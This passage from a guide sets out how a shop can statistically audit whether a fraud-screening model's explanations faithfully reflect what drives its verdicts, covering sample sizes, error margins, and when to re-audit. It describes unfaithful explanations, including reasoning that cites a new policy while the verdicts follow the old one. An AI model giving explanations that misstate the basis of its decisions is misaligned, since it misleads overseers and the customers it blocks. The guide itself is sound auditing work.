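Suppose the shop changes one detail in each of 400 orders, and 35 percent of the new explanations mention that detail. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The rate among orders whose verdict changed is more important. If only 40 verdicts changed, and 14 of those explanations mention the detail, the rate is again 35 percent, but the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent.

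The shop should therefore decide how many changed verdicts it needs, then calculate how many edits to test. This table assumes that the mention rate is 35 percent and that one edit in ten changes the verdict.

| Margin, in points | Changed verdicts needed | Edited orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39 | 390 |
| 10 | 88 | 880 |
| 5 | 350 | 3,500 |

A small pilot gives a first estimate of how often edits change the verdict. The shop can get more changed verdicts from the same number of edits by choosing orders with scores near the threshold, but the result then applies only to borderline orders. Ten edits to one order provide less information than one edit to each of ten orders, because the student's explanations of the same order tend to be similar.

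The formula fails when the rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If all 40 explanations mention the changed detail, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. A direct calculation at 95 percent confidence shows that up to about 7 percent of such explanations could still omit the detail.

Comparing two versions of the student takes more cases than measuring one. With 40 changed verdicts from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 21 points, so the shop could not tell whether a fall in the mention rate from 50 to 35 percent was real. With 350 from each, the margin is about 7 points, and the same fall would be clear.

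### When to repeat the audit

An audit covers one model, under one policy, on one mix of cases, so the shop should repeat the audit whenever it retrains the student or replaces the base model. If customers see a summary instead of the full trace, the shop should also audit the summaries again whenever it changes the program that writes them.

A new policy also requires a new faithfulness test, even for models such as gpt-oss-safeguard that need no retraining. The new rule may appear in the model's reasoning while its verdicts still follow the old one. The most useful test cases are those where the old and new policies lead to different verdicts.

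Audits work better with two sets of orders. Running a fixed set on every version shows what changed in the student, while a fresh sample of recent orders shows how well the explanations work on current traffic. Between audits, the shop can track the share of orders it flags, how often the reasoning contradicts the verdict, and how often explanations cite each field. A sudden shift in any of these is a reason to audit early.

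Changes in traffic are easy to miss because nobody at the shop has to approve them. Suppose the shop starts selling laptops, and honest orders between 900 and 1,000 dollars become ten times as common. The student and the policy haven't changed, but the price rule now blocks many more honest customers, and the explanations they receive still cite devices and addresses.
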